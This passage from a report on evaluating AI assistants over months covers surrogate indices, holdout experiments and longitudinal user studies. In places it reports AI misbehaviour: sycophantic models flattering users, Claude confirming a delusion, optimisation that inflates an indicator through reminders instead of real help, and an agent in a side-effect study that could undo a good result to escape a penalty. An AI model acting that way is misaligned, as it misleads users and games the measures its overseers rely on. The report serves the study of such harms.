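Suppose that in past records, users who said their problem was settled were 30 percentage points more likely to be better off later, and users who had taken the recommended step, such as disputing a charge, were 20 points more likely, in each case holding the other answer fixed. If a new version raises the share who say the problem is settled by 20 points and lowers the share who take the step by 10, the index predicts a gain of 0.3 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 4 points in the share who are better off later. An index based only on the first question would not count the drop in users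 taking the step.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. Assignment in the new experiment must be random, or at least random after adjusting for users' background. The early outcomes must together satisfy Prentice's criterion. And people with the same early outcomes and background must have the same average late outcomes in both data sets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. Researchers cannot test the last two assumptions without late outcomes from the new experiment.

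Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. They used past records from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to predict the result of an experiment in Riverside, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 outside it. Nine years of data showed that the programme had raised Riverside's average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. The researchers hid the later years and compared two estimates:

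| Quarters of early data | Effect on employment so far | Effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index was close to the true effect. The effect measured up to then was nearly twice as large, because the programme's benefit later faded. With only three quarters of data, the estimate would have been 4.2 points with a standard error of only 0.4, and an analyst would have had no way to tell that three more quarters were needed. People in the programme did 2.4 points better than others with the same first three quarters, but this could be seen only in the late outcomes.

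The assumptions held only in part. Prentice's criterion came close to holding. With six quarters of data, the remaining difference between people in the programme and others with the same early outcomes was a negligible 0.4 points. Comparability failed because people in Riverside had slightly lower employment than people elsewhere with the same early outcomes. The index probably stayed accurate despite this because a shift that affects everyone equally cancels out when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. If Athey and colleagues had not assumed Prentice's criterion, the same six quarters would have been compatible with any effect from −18.6 to 12.4 points, so their estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

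Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, ran similar checks on nine trials of programmes such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, with late outcomes 5 to 20 years after treatment. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, which they attribute partly to missing surrogates. Its standard errors were about half the size of those from the real late outcomes. They found no sign that the index was less biased when its model predicted late outcomes more accurately, so the makers can't validate an index by showing that it predicts well for past users.

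The index can also overestimate effects. According to *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021), this tends to happen when early gains in the past records led to further investment. For instance, if the makers used to offer free expert help to users who had made a good start, the model would attribute the benefits of that help to the good start.

### Learning from past experiments

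Companies that run thousands of randomised tests a year can use their past tests to check how well early results match later ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most participants thought that early and late effects rarely have opposite signs. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early effect on the same outcome. In 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, companies gain more from running extra tests in the time saved than from the greater reliability of long tests.

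However, two months is not very long, and it is easier to make the right decision than to estimate an effect accurately. In California the early effect on employment always had the right sign, even when it was nearly double the long-run effect. That would have been enough to decide whether to run the programme at all, but not to weigh its benefits against its costs.

The workshop's participants thought reversals more likely when a company changes the quality of its content, gets more money out of a game's players, or changes prices. When YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above that of a comparison group after three months. An assistant that becomes more pleasant and less useful is also changing in quality, so the rarity of reversals in ordinary product tests gives its makers little reassurance.

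Suppose the makers have 50 past experiments with both one-week and three-month results. They could plot the late effects against the early ones and use the slope to predict late effects from new early ones. The workshop's participants preferred this to learning from ordinary user records, where people with more free time, for example, are more active both early and late. But Sigerson and colleagues explain that a simple regression can reintroduce the same problem. Each experiment measures both effects on the same users, so if one group happens to include more people with free time, its early and late estimates both rise.

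For example, suppose changing the early indicator does not affect the late outcome, but ordinary users who score one point higher on the indicator score half a point higher on the outcome, on average. If true early effects vary across experiments with a standard deviation of 1 point, and noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the regression slope will be 0.5 × 4/(1 + 4) = 0.4, when the true slope is zero. With 16 times as many users in each experiment, the false slope falls to 0.1.

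Splitting the experiments removes this error without more users. The makers randomly divide each experiment's users into halves A and B and estimate the early effect Ŝ and the late effect Ŷ separately in each. They then calculate

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat S_A, \hat Y_B)}{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat S_A, \hat S_B)}$$

across experiments. Chance errors in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so on average they add nothing to either covariance. The slope is still wrong if changes that raise the indicator also tend to affect the outcome by some other route.

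Few companies have enough long experiments to learn much this way. They need at least one for each indicator in the index, and a slope learned from changes to notifications may be useless for changes to ranking. Companies also tend to end experiments early when the results are very good or very bad, so their records contain little evidence of how well an indicator predicts serious harm.

### Why training can break a validated indicator

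Past experiments show what happened when a company changed its product for ordinary reasons, not when it was trying to raise the indicator. Sigerson and colleagues describe a team that sends notifications every seven days because activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60. Athey and colleagues note that clicks on advertisements may predict purchases while the advertisements are informative, but not once they become clickbait. They suggest adding time spent on the seller's website to the index, which would help detect clickbait until someone found a way to increase that time as well.

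An early indicator can mispredict the late outcome even if it was validated in randomised experiments. Suppose a new version of a system can raise the one-week indicator by being more useful or by sending more reminders. Each point gained through usefulness raises the late outcome by 1 point, and each point gained through reminders lowers it by 0.5. In past experiments, the effects from usefulness had a standard deviation of 1 point and those from reminders only 0.2, so early and late effects correlated at 0.96, and the late effect rose by 0.94 points per point of early effect. Training then raises the indicator by 0.5 points through usefulness and 3 through reminders, because reminders are an easier way to raise it. The makers predict that the late outcome will rise by 3.3 points, but it falls by 1.

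Rechecking the relationship between an early indicator and a late outcome may not reveal the harm done by optimising the indicator. In an example from Heckman and colleagues, classroom training gives one group of trainees a long-run gain of 100 and an early score of 20. For a second group, the figures are 30 and 10. Help with job search gives either group a gain of 40 and a score of 40. Staff who aim for long-run gains send the first group to class and the second to job search, for an average gain of 70. Staff rewarded for early scores send everyone to job search, and the average gain falls to 40. An analyst who has only the new data sees the same score and gain in both groups, and cannot tell that the first group would have gained more from classroom training.

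Some evidence suggests that an index can remain reliable after one round of optimisation. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index to choose which customers a company should target, then tracked revenue for 18 months. After the first month of data, effects estimated with the index were indistinguishable from the real ones. Choosing customers by their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues add that the comparison between targeting by the index and targeting by the true outcome had little statistical power. The study also tested only a single choice of customers, which exerts far less optimisation pressure than months of training.

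To re-validate an indicator, the makers must therefore test it on versions they have trained to raise it. They could train several versions with different amounts of pressure, randomly assign users to these or an untrained version, and record the late effects they predict from the one-week results. Once the calls are complete, they compare the predictions with the real effects and check whether users with the same one-week result do equally well later on every version. With about 1,000 completed calls per version, they would detect an error of 6 percentage points four times out of five. Detecting a 2-point error as reliably would take about 9,400 calls per version. Longer holdouts can provide outcomes beyond three months.

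The result applies only up to the optimisation pressure tested, and the makers may exceed that before the calls come in. It is safer to keep at least one early indicator out of training and use it only for release decisions, although choosing the best version every month also puts some optimisation pressure on it.

### Accepting, combining or rejecting an indicator

Developers can rely on a single indicator for a release decision if it has correctly predicted the late effects of versions trained about as hard as the new one. They should allow for its past prediction errors as well as sampling noise. Suppose the indicator predicts a gain of 3 points with a standard error of 0.6, but its earlier predictions typically missed by 2 points. Combining both sources of error gives a standard error of √(0.6² + 2²), or about 2.1, so the gain may well be zero.

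Combining indicators makes sense when a version can affect users in several ways and each indicator measures a different effect. A second question that measures nearly the same thing as the first adds little information. The workshop's participants preferred simple combinations, because people stop trusting an index when nobody can explain why it moved. If the indicators move in opposite directions, as when more users say their problem is settled but fewer have done anything about it, the makers should find out why before they trust the total.

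The makers should reject an indicator if training can easily raise it without helping anyone, or if it is supported only by a correlation among users. They should also reject one that wrongly predicted the direction of the late effect in a large randomised comparison, unless they understand why and can rule out the same cause in the new version. Where a late harm could be severe and might show no early signs, as in the arrhythmia trial, no early indicator is enough on its own, and the makers have to limit the new version to a small group of users until the late outcomes are known.

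## Building comparisons that show delayed and cumulative effects

Late outcomes are informative only if the team compares them with a suitable baseline. A team that releases every month usually compares each version with the last one. Suppose quality falls by 0.3 points with every release, and each version's average score has a standard error of 1. The difference between two versions then has a standard error of √2, or about 1.4, so the drop from one version to the next is only about 0.2 standard errors. If the team blocks releases that score significantly worse at the 5% level, it will block each of these about 8% of the time, compared with 5% for a release that is no worse than the last. Comparing the twenty-first version with the first, however, would show a drop of about 6 points, or 4.2 standard errors, which the team would almost certainly notice.

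Adding up the monthly comparisons doesn't help much. If the makers measure both versions afresh each time, the sum of twenty differences has a standard error of 6.3, which is more than the whole decline. They need to compare the current version directly with a fixed early one. In this example, that would give them an 80% chance of detecting the decline after about 12 releases.

A fixed reference costs money because somebody has to keep the old version running and secure. It also goes out of date. If a tax rule changes in June, January's version will give worse advice in December than it did in January. If outdated facts lower its score by 2 points, a true decline of 6 points in how well the assistant handles problems will look like a decline of 4. The makers can leave out questions whose answers have changed, or give both versions the same up-to-date documents. They can also adopt a new reference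 every year and measure the gap between the old and new references before they retire the old one. A three-year comparison then adds up three differences and has a standard error of 2.4, whereas adding up 36 monthly differences would give a standard error of 8.5.

### Keeping some people on the old version

Testing an old version on today's users shows how the assistant has changed, but not what months of use have done to people. To measure that, its developers need a holdout, a randomly chosen group that stays on the old version or goes without the assistant.

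Since 2013, Facebook has shown no newsfeed ads to a random 0.5% of its users, as Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. In 2022 the researchers offered 53,083 users, some with ads and some without, between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month, and made some of the offers real. The median user wanted $31.95 in the group without ads and $31.04 in the group with them, not a significant difference. But users with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, according to slides on the same experiment by Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

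Ads may have benefits that offset the annoyance, such as helping people discover products. The valuations are also too imprecise to rule out a loss as large as the 9.4% fall in time spent, which would be about $3.00. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −$3.06 to +$1.25.

### An effect that grew for a year

A short holdout can badly underestimate an effect. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied how many ads listeners heard on the mobile app of the music service Pandora from June 2014 to April 2016. Breaks came 3, 4 or 6 times an hour and contained an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads, which made nine combinations. Each combination was assigned to 1% of listeners, or about 1.8 million people, and another 10% formed a control group. Listeners kept their assignment for all 21 months, and new listeners got one when they joined. Unsold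 slots and listening on other devices narrowed the planned range to an actual range of 2.7 to 5.0 ads an hour.

At first, 10% more ads reduced listening by about 0.2%. The effect grew for 12 to 15 months before levelling off, and ended at about 0.7%. By the final month, the group with the most ads listened for 2.9% fewer hours than the control group, and the group with the fewest ads listened for 1.8% more. A test of one or two months could have underestimated the long-run effect by a factor of three. Most of the decline came from people listening on fewer days or not at all, and little from shorter listening on the days they tuned in. Goli and colleagues suggest that listeners gradually noticed the change and adjusted their habits.

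The trial's registry entry, Reiley's *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Advertising* (2018), dates from two years after the trial ended, so the researchers could have chosen their analysis after seeing the data. Such a choice is unlikely to explain the result, because the main estimate is 18 times its standard error.

How long an effect takes to settle also depends on the outcome measured. In a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users over 18 months, the effect on listening took over a year to stabilise, but the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months, according to *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*.

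Comparing existing users would have been cheaper but much less accurate. In the experiment, each extra ad per hour reduced listening by 2.1%. When Goli and colleagues used the ordinary variation among 18 million control listeners, their estimates ranged from 3.5% to 11.5%, depending on the statistical method. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears an ad, so people who listen for many hours run out of ads. This makes it look as if fewer ads cause more listening. The assistant's makers would face similar problems if they compared heavy users with light ones.

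### Separating a lasting change from an immediate one

The difference between a holdout group and everyone else combines the immediate effect of the current version with the effect of past use on people. Google's advertising team wanted to measure only the second effect, because it was studying whether users learn to ignore ads after seeing poor ones or pay more attention to them after seeing good ones. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) reports that this learned change was often much smaller than the immediate effect of altering the ads, which varied with the season and other updates. The team found it basically impossible to remove that variation with a statistical model, so it changed the experiment.

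An invented example shows how their design works. Suppose a new version of the assistant sounds more confident, so users check its advice less often. The makers randomly give people the old or the new version for three months, then record how many check important advice elsewhere:

| Version used for the past three months | Checks, with the old version now | Checks, with the new version now |
|---|---|---|
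| Old | 40% | 35% |
| New | 30% | 25% |

An ordinary holdout compares people who stayed on the old version (40%) with people who stayed on the new one (25%), a difference of 15 percentage points. If the makers then give both groups the old version, the difference falls to 10 points, which is the lasting change because both groups now see the same replies. The other 5 points come from the new version's tone.

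Hohnhold and colleagues call this final phase, in which both groups get the same treatment, a post-period. They also treat both groups alike before the experiment to check that the groups start out the same. A post-period gives no results until the treatment ends, which can take months, so they ran a second experiment alongside the first. Every day, they picked a fresh random sample from a large pool of users who almost always got the old treatment, gave them the new one for that day, and compared them with the users who had been on it all along. This comparison matches the right-hand column of the table and shows the lasting change as it develops.

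*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) describes studies of Google's ads that usually lasted about three months. Across ten changes to the ads, users' willingness to click approached a new level along roughly exponential curves. The paper attributes this change to the quality of the ads that users had seen or clicked before. Google then halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages over two years. One of the launches that reduced the number of ads was extended to another 10% of traffic each week for ten weeks. Gwern reviews such experiments in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* and reads from the Google researchers' graph that click rates in the first group to get the change rose by at least 18% relative to a holdout. Part of this rise was immediate, and the rest built up over the following weeks.

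LinkedIn used nearly the same design. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, kept about a million members on each of several ad densities and used a pool of about 50 million for the short exposures. After three months, the learned effect on clicks and revenue was much smaller than the immediate one. At Pandora, by contrast, most of the long-run effect built up after the first months. LinkedIn's visual ads may bother people less than audio ads that interrupt music. But most of the learned effects had not levelled off, so three months was too short to show how large they would become.

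Less active members also took longer to change. Someone who opens an app daily uses a new version about 90 times in three months, while someone who opens it monthly uses it three times. The makers should therefore also consider how often people use the assistant when deciding how long to run a test.

### Baselines for an agent's side effects

Designers face a similar choice of reference when a single AI agent acts in an environment and they want to penalise it for side effects. They need to decide which state of the world to compare the result with. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent

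$$r - \beta\, d(s;\, s')$$

at each step, where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the current state s deviates from a baseline state s′, and β sets the size of the penalty. They compare three baselines:

- Starting state: the world as the agent found it. The agent then pays for changes that other people make, and may try to prevent them. In a simulated restaurant, it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry customer can't eat it.
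- Inaction from the start: the world as it would be if the agent had never done anything. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent can collect the reward, then put the vase back on the belt to end the penalty.
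- Inaction from the previous step: the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its last action. Any penalty for rescuing the vase comes once, at the moment of the rescue, and putting the vase back doesn't refund it.

The last baseline removes the incentive to undo good results, but it can miss delayed harm. Suppose the deviation is the number of extra broken vases, and the agent puts an intact vase on the belt, where it will fall two steps later. Right after the action, the penalty is zero because the vase is intact, as it would have been without the action. When the vase breaks two steps later, the penalty is zero again because the vase would have broken even if the agent had skipped its most recent action.

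Krakovna and colleagues solve this by simulating the consequences forward. Starting from the state after the action and from the state without it, they work out what would happen if the agent did nothing more. If b_k is the number of broken vases k steps ahead with the action and b′_k the number without it, the penalty in this example is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,(b_k - b'_k)$$

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count. A vase that breaks after two steps adds γ², which is 0.81 if γ is 0.9. If it broke after 20 steps, it would add only 0.12, so the agent might still accept the harm. Raising γ to 0.99 increases that figure to 0.82. An alternative method compares the two futures at a single later step, which is easier to compute but misses anything that happens after that step.

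Krakovna and colleagues measured deviation by how much harder it became to reach other states or achieve other goals. In small grid worlds, agents using these measures with the previous-step baseline neither interfered with the sushi nor put the vase back. However, the researchers gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, and their exact calculation is impractical in larger environments. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If a car on a winding road would crash without steering, an agent driving it would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

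Comparing each release with the last misses delayed harms, as the previous-step baseline does. Suppose advice from June's version makes some users miss a tax deadline in September. If the makers compare August's version with September's that month, they will find no difference, because people in both groups used June's version and missed the deadline equally often. To detect the harm, the makers would have had to keep a random group on May's version when June's came out, and follow that group and June's users until September. They can't simulate their users' lives accurately, so they have to wait for the real outcomes.

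### When people drop out

A long comparison gives people time to leave, and a bad version may drive away the users it serves worst. Suppose the makers assign 1,000 users to each of two versions and call them all after three months. On the old version, everyone answers and 600 are better off. On the new version, only 560 are better off, but 100 of those who aren't have quit and don't answer. The makers then see 560 good outcomes among 900 answers, or 62%, compared with 60% for the old version, and wrongly conclude that the new version is better.

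They should try to reach everyone they assigned, including people who have quit, and calculate how much the missing answers could change the result. If none of the 100 were better off, the new version's true share would be 56%, and if all of them were, it would be 66%. The old version's 60% lies within that range, so they can't tell from the data which version is better. At Pandora, about 40% of the drop in listening came from people who had stopped using the service by the final month. A study of only the remaining listeners would have missed that part.

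The groups may also differ in their willingness to answer a survey. In the Facebook study, 3.1% of users without ads completed the survey after seeing the invitation, compared with 2.4% of users with ads. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reweighted the answers using Meta's data on its users, and got similar results either way. Weighting can't correct for differences that Meta doesn't record. Users in both groups had been on Facebook for similar lengths of time, which is some evidence that ads had not driven many people away.

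Facebook and Pandora both kept adding new users to every experimental group. This keeps the groups large, but newcomers have had little exposure, so they can dilute a slow effect. Among Pandora listeners who were active the month before the test, each extra ad per hour cut listening by 2.3%, compared with 2.1% among all listeners. That gap could be chance, but it would still help to report results by joining date.

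### When one group affects the other

If June's version spreads a false claim about rent law, its users may repeat the claim to friends on the old version. The claim then harms both groups, so the comparison underestimates the harm. Goli and colleagues accept that word of mouth could have had this effect at Pandora, though they think it was negligible because listeners rarely compare how many ads they hear.

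One remedy is to assign everyone in a workplace or town to the same version. This requires more people, because colleagues tend to have similar outcomes. With m users per workplace and a correlation of ρ between colleagues' outcomes, the makers need 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many users. With 50 users per workplace and a correlation of 0.02, that is about twice as many.

Gwern tested banner ads on a personal website by randomising two-day blocks of time instead of individual visitors. The whole site showed or hid ads during each block, because readers put off by ads might share fewer links and so reduce visits by people who had never seen the ads. After 288 days and 251,164 sessions, Gwern estimated that showing ads to every visitor would cut traffic by 14%. The blocks depended on the date in each visitor's browser, so some visitors in other time zones saw ads on ad-free days, and the analysis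 had to correct for this. Alternating blocks can detect influence that spreads within a day or two, but they are unsuitable for delayed harms because damage from a block with ads may appear in a later block without them.

A holdout also can't show what would happen if everyone's treatment changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that if Facebook removed ads for all its users, the products, prices and content available to them would change. Suppose a new version of the assistant writes better job applications. Its users get more interviews than the holdout, but partly by taking them from other applicants. If everyone had the new version, much of that gain would disappear.

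### Withholding a version, or continuing it

Users in Facebook's holdout group don't know they are in it, and no ethics board reviewed the study of their valuations. Missing out on ads is a small burden, but an old version of the assistant that gives worse medical advice could do real harm, so its makers need a stronger justification for keeping people on it. The case for a holdout is strongest while nobody knows which version is better for users. If the old version has a known danger, the makers should fix it for everyone, even though the comparison will then no longer be with the unchanged old version. They should also tell people about the comparison, let them leave it, and keep the group no larger than they need.

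A staggered release lets a product's makers test a new version without withholding it from anyone permanently. If they release it to a random tenth of users each week, as in Google's ten-week launch, they can compare early and late groups until everybody has it. They will miss any harm that takes longer than the rollout to appear, unless they keep a small holdout. Introducing a change gradually can also reduce risk. Pandora took six weeks to phase in its new ad levels in case a sudden increase jarred listeners.

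Continuing a treatment can be harder to defend than withholding one. When evidence suggests that a new version harms people, its makers can't keep them on it just to measure the harm more precisely. That is why researchers stopped treatment with the two arrhythmia drugs early. The makers can still move everyone to the safer version and follow up both groups. As in Google's post-period, any remaining difference between the groups must come from the earlier exposure.

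### Choosing the reference, length and sample size

The right reference depends on what the makers want to know:

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Has the assistant got worse over many releases? | The current version and a fixed early one, given to new users in the same weeks |
| Has one release caused a late harm? | Users who received it and users who stayed on the previous version |
| Have months of use changed people? | Long-term users of the old and new versions, after both groups switch to the same version |
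| Are people better off with the assistant at all? | People with access and people without |

The comparison should last at least as long as the slowest harm the makers consider plausible would take to appear, plus the time exposure takes to build up. For tax advice, that may be more than a year. If an effect approaches its final level along an exponential curve, the makers can estimate how much is still to come. Suppose the loss is 1 point after three months, 1.5 after six and 1.75 after nine. Each three-month increase is half the previous one, so the loss should settle at about 2 points. Noise makes such estimates rough, and the curve can't predict a harm that hasn't started yet, such as a fine for a missed deadline.

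To set the sample size, the makers first choose the smallest loss δ they need to detect. If outcomes have a standard deviation of σ, two equal groups need about 16σ²/δ² completed outcomes each to detect that loss four times out of five. In the earlier example, every monthly release lowers well-being by 0.005 standard deviations. Detecting the loss from a single release would require about 630,000 people per group, but detecting two years of accumulated losses would require only about 1,100.

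If the makers can measure outcomes for a very large number of people outside the holdout, the holdout needs only half as many people, or about 550. But if only a fifth of them can still be reached after two years, the makers have to start with about 2,750. Starting with more people also doesn't correct for differences between those who answer and those who don't, so spending part of the budget on reaching people who have left may be more useful than enlarging the holdout.

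## Following the users of AI systems for weeks and months

Researchers have begun to follow people who use AI systems, though for weeks rather than years. Developers can use these studies to check how well a user's rating at the end of one chat predicts what happens to that user afterwards.

### When liking fades and attachment grows

Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience and wanting to repeat it. The two usually go together, but people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less, such as gambling. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a friendly AI can make people keep wanting to use it even as they enjoy it less. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model, ranging from cold and formal to intensely warm. To do this, they strengthened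 or weakened a pattern in the model's internal activity that produces relationship-seeking behaviour, such as jokes, displays of emotion and claims of human experiences.

They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for four weeks of weekday chats, each lasting 5 to 10 minutes, and 89% finished. After the first chat, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth chat, the lead had shrunk to 4 points because the warm versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more so. A single-session test would have identified the more engaging style but overstated its eventual lead nearly threefold. Participants found both styles about equally helpful throughout.

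By contrast, sadness at the end of conversations was 6 points higher on average with the warm versions, and it increased over the month. People who had used a warm version were also 6 points more interested in AI companionship at the end of the study. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one chat, warmth had no detectable effect on this interest a month later.

The evidence that people wanted the AI more is weaker than the evidence that its appeal faded. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants came to like the AI less while missing it more, but about a quarter would fit that description if individual trends were pure noise. The difference between the randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one,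 about one more person showed this pattern (p = 0.025 in a one-sided test).

Appeal and attachment both peaked at the moderately warm version, halfway between the unmodified model and the warmest one. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway to that peak. Developers who keep choosing the version people prefer on first use could therefore move closer to the style that creates the most attachment.

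### Three weeks of flattering advice

An AI system is sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them without good reason, as a widely criticised GPT-4o update did in 2025. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on how such a system affects people who ask about their personal conflicts. According to *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026), people became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to resolve the conflict. These changes followed a single conversation, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasts or grows.

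Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) extended this work to three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of the same model, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

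People found the sycophantic version more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after talking to it. Yet over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral version (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Their preference for advice from friends and family over advice from the AI was also 0.37 points weaker. Both differences are about 0.2 standard deviations. If the assistant's makers had chosen a version by its ratings after each chat, they would have picked the one whose users were less satisfied with their social interactions.

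Of the four main outcomes Ibrahim and colleagues named in advance, only the preference for advice changed. Sycophancy had no detectable effect on how well people felt other humans understood them, on their intellectual humility or on how they rated themselves against the average person. Participants also spent as much time with others as before. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so that result needs repeating. Because the trial compared two versions of an AI, it can't show whether the sycophantic one lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

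In a further experiment by the same team, with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation about a conflict with a sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more than those who talked to a neutral AI. This result does not fit easily with Cheng and colleagues' findings. One possible explanation is that the harm in earlier experiments came partly from the AI not pushing back, and a neutral AI doesn't push back either.

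The results of the two longer trials also conflict. People felt increasingly understood by the AI in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, but less and less understood in Kirk and colleagues'. The models, topics and questions all differed, so the makers of an assistant can't assume that either trend applies to it.

### Null results and benefits

Kirk and colleagues found no effect of warmth on emotional health after four weeks, and their 95% interval (−0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations) rules out all but very small effects. People who discussed personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had only one chat, so the personal conversations may have failed to help rather than directly caused harm.

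*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment with 981 people. Each person was randomly assigned to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. Neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes.

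This last result doesn't show that heavy use is harmful. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that the study's researchers didn't randomise the amount of use, and that people who are becoming lonelier may turn to a chatbot more often. The study doesn't show that chatbots help either. According to an earlier version of the study's paper, participants were less lonely at the end than at the start, but they all had a chatbot, so their loneliness might have fallen without one.

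The assistant's makers could test the effect of heavier use by sending reminders to a random half of users. Suppose the reminders raise average use by 10 minutes a day and lower average well-being by 0.02 standard deviations. If the reminders affect well-being only by increasing use, then each extra 10 minutes a day lowers well-being by about 0.02 standard deviations, at least among people who respond to reminders. Detecting a loss this small would take about 40,000 people in each group.

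Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people readily followed an AI's personal advice but their well-being did not improve. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, cite this as evidence that users' approval is a poor guide to whether they benefit.

The clearest benefits come from chatbots built for treatment. Therabot was trained on simulated cognitive behavioural therapy dialogues written by a team that included a psychiatrist and a psychologist (Psychiatric News, 2025). Its trial enrolled 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating, gave 106 of them access and put the rest on a waiting list. The researchers prompted users to chat every day for four weeks, then let them choose whether to chat for another four. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points with Therabot and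 by 4.2 points on the waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so part of the difference may come from attention and hope. The result is also weak evidence about general assistants, which are trained for other purposes. Still, trials of mental-health chatbots usually find small to moderate reductions in distress, so weeks of use can help people when the system is designed for treatment.

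### Doctors without their AI

Long use can also change what people can do on their own. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool to highlight suspicious growths during colonoscopies. After its introduction, doctors used the tool or not depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of unaided examinations that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

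Doctors may have come to rely on the tool and looked less carefully without it. But the study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, and other things changed at the same time. The clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 734 of them with AI, so their workload had risen by almost three-quarters. Even with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before the tool arrived. If the only change was a loss of unaided skill, that would be surprising unless the loss outweighed the tool's help. Busier doctors or healthier patients could explain why detection fell both with and without AI.

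A stronger study would introduce the tool at randomly chosen clinics first and test all the doctors on the same recorded examinations, without AI, before and after. The assistant's makers could run a similar test by asking long-term users and a holdout group to find the traps in a sample lease without its help.

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, suspect that relying on AI does more damage to skills people are still learning than to established ones, but they note that nobody has systematically documented this among people early in their careers. They recommend tracking how well people perform unaided.

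Losing a skill is not always a harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. For a doctor who relies on a tool, the harm depends on how often the tool is unavailable or wrong, and whether the doctor would notice its errors.

### Ratings at the time and regret afterwards

Sharma and colleagues mainly study how AI conversations can lead people to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really theirs or to actions that conflict with their values. Their Anthropic study used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three effects appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships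 and lifestyle and in less than 1% of those about software.

Some conversations contained signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048%, users had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had acted against their values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted.

To see how users rated such conversations, the researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than average, and the same was true of conversations in which they had already adopted a false belief. Approval was below average only where users had acted against their values or made value judgements that weren't their own, and in these conversations they often expressed regret. Users therefore seem to give lower ratings only once they have noticed the harm, and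 most who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them.

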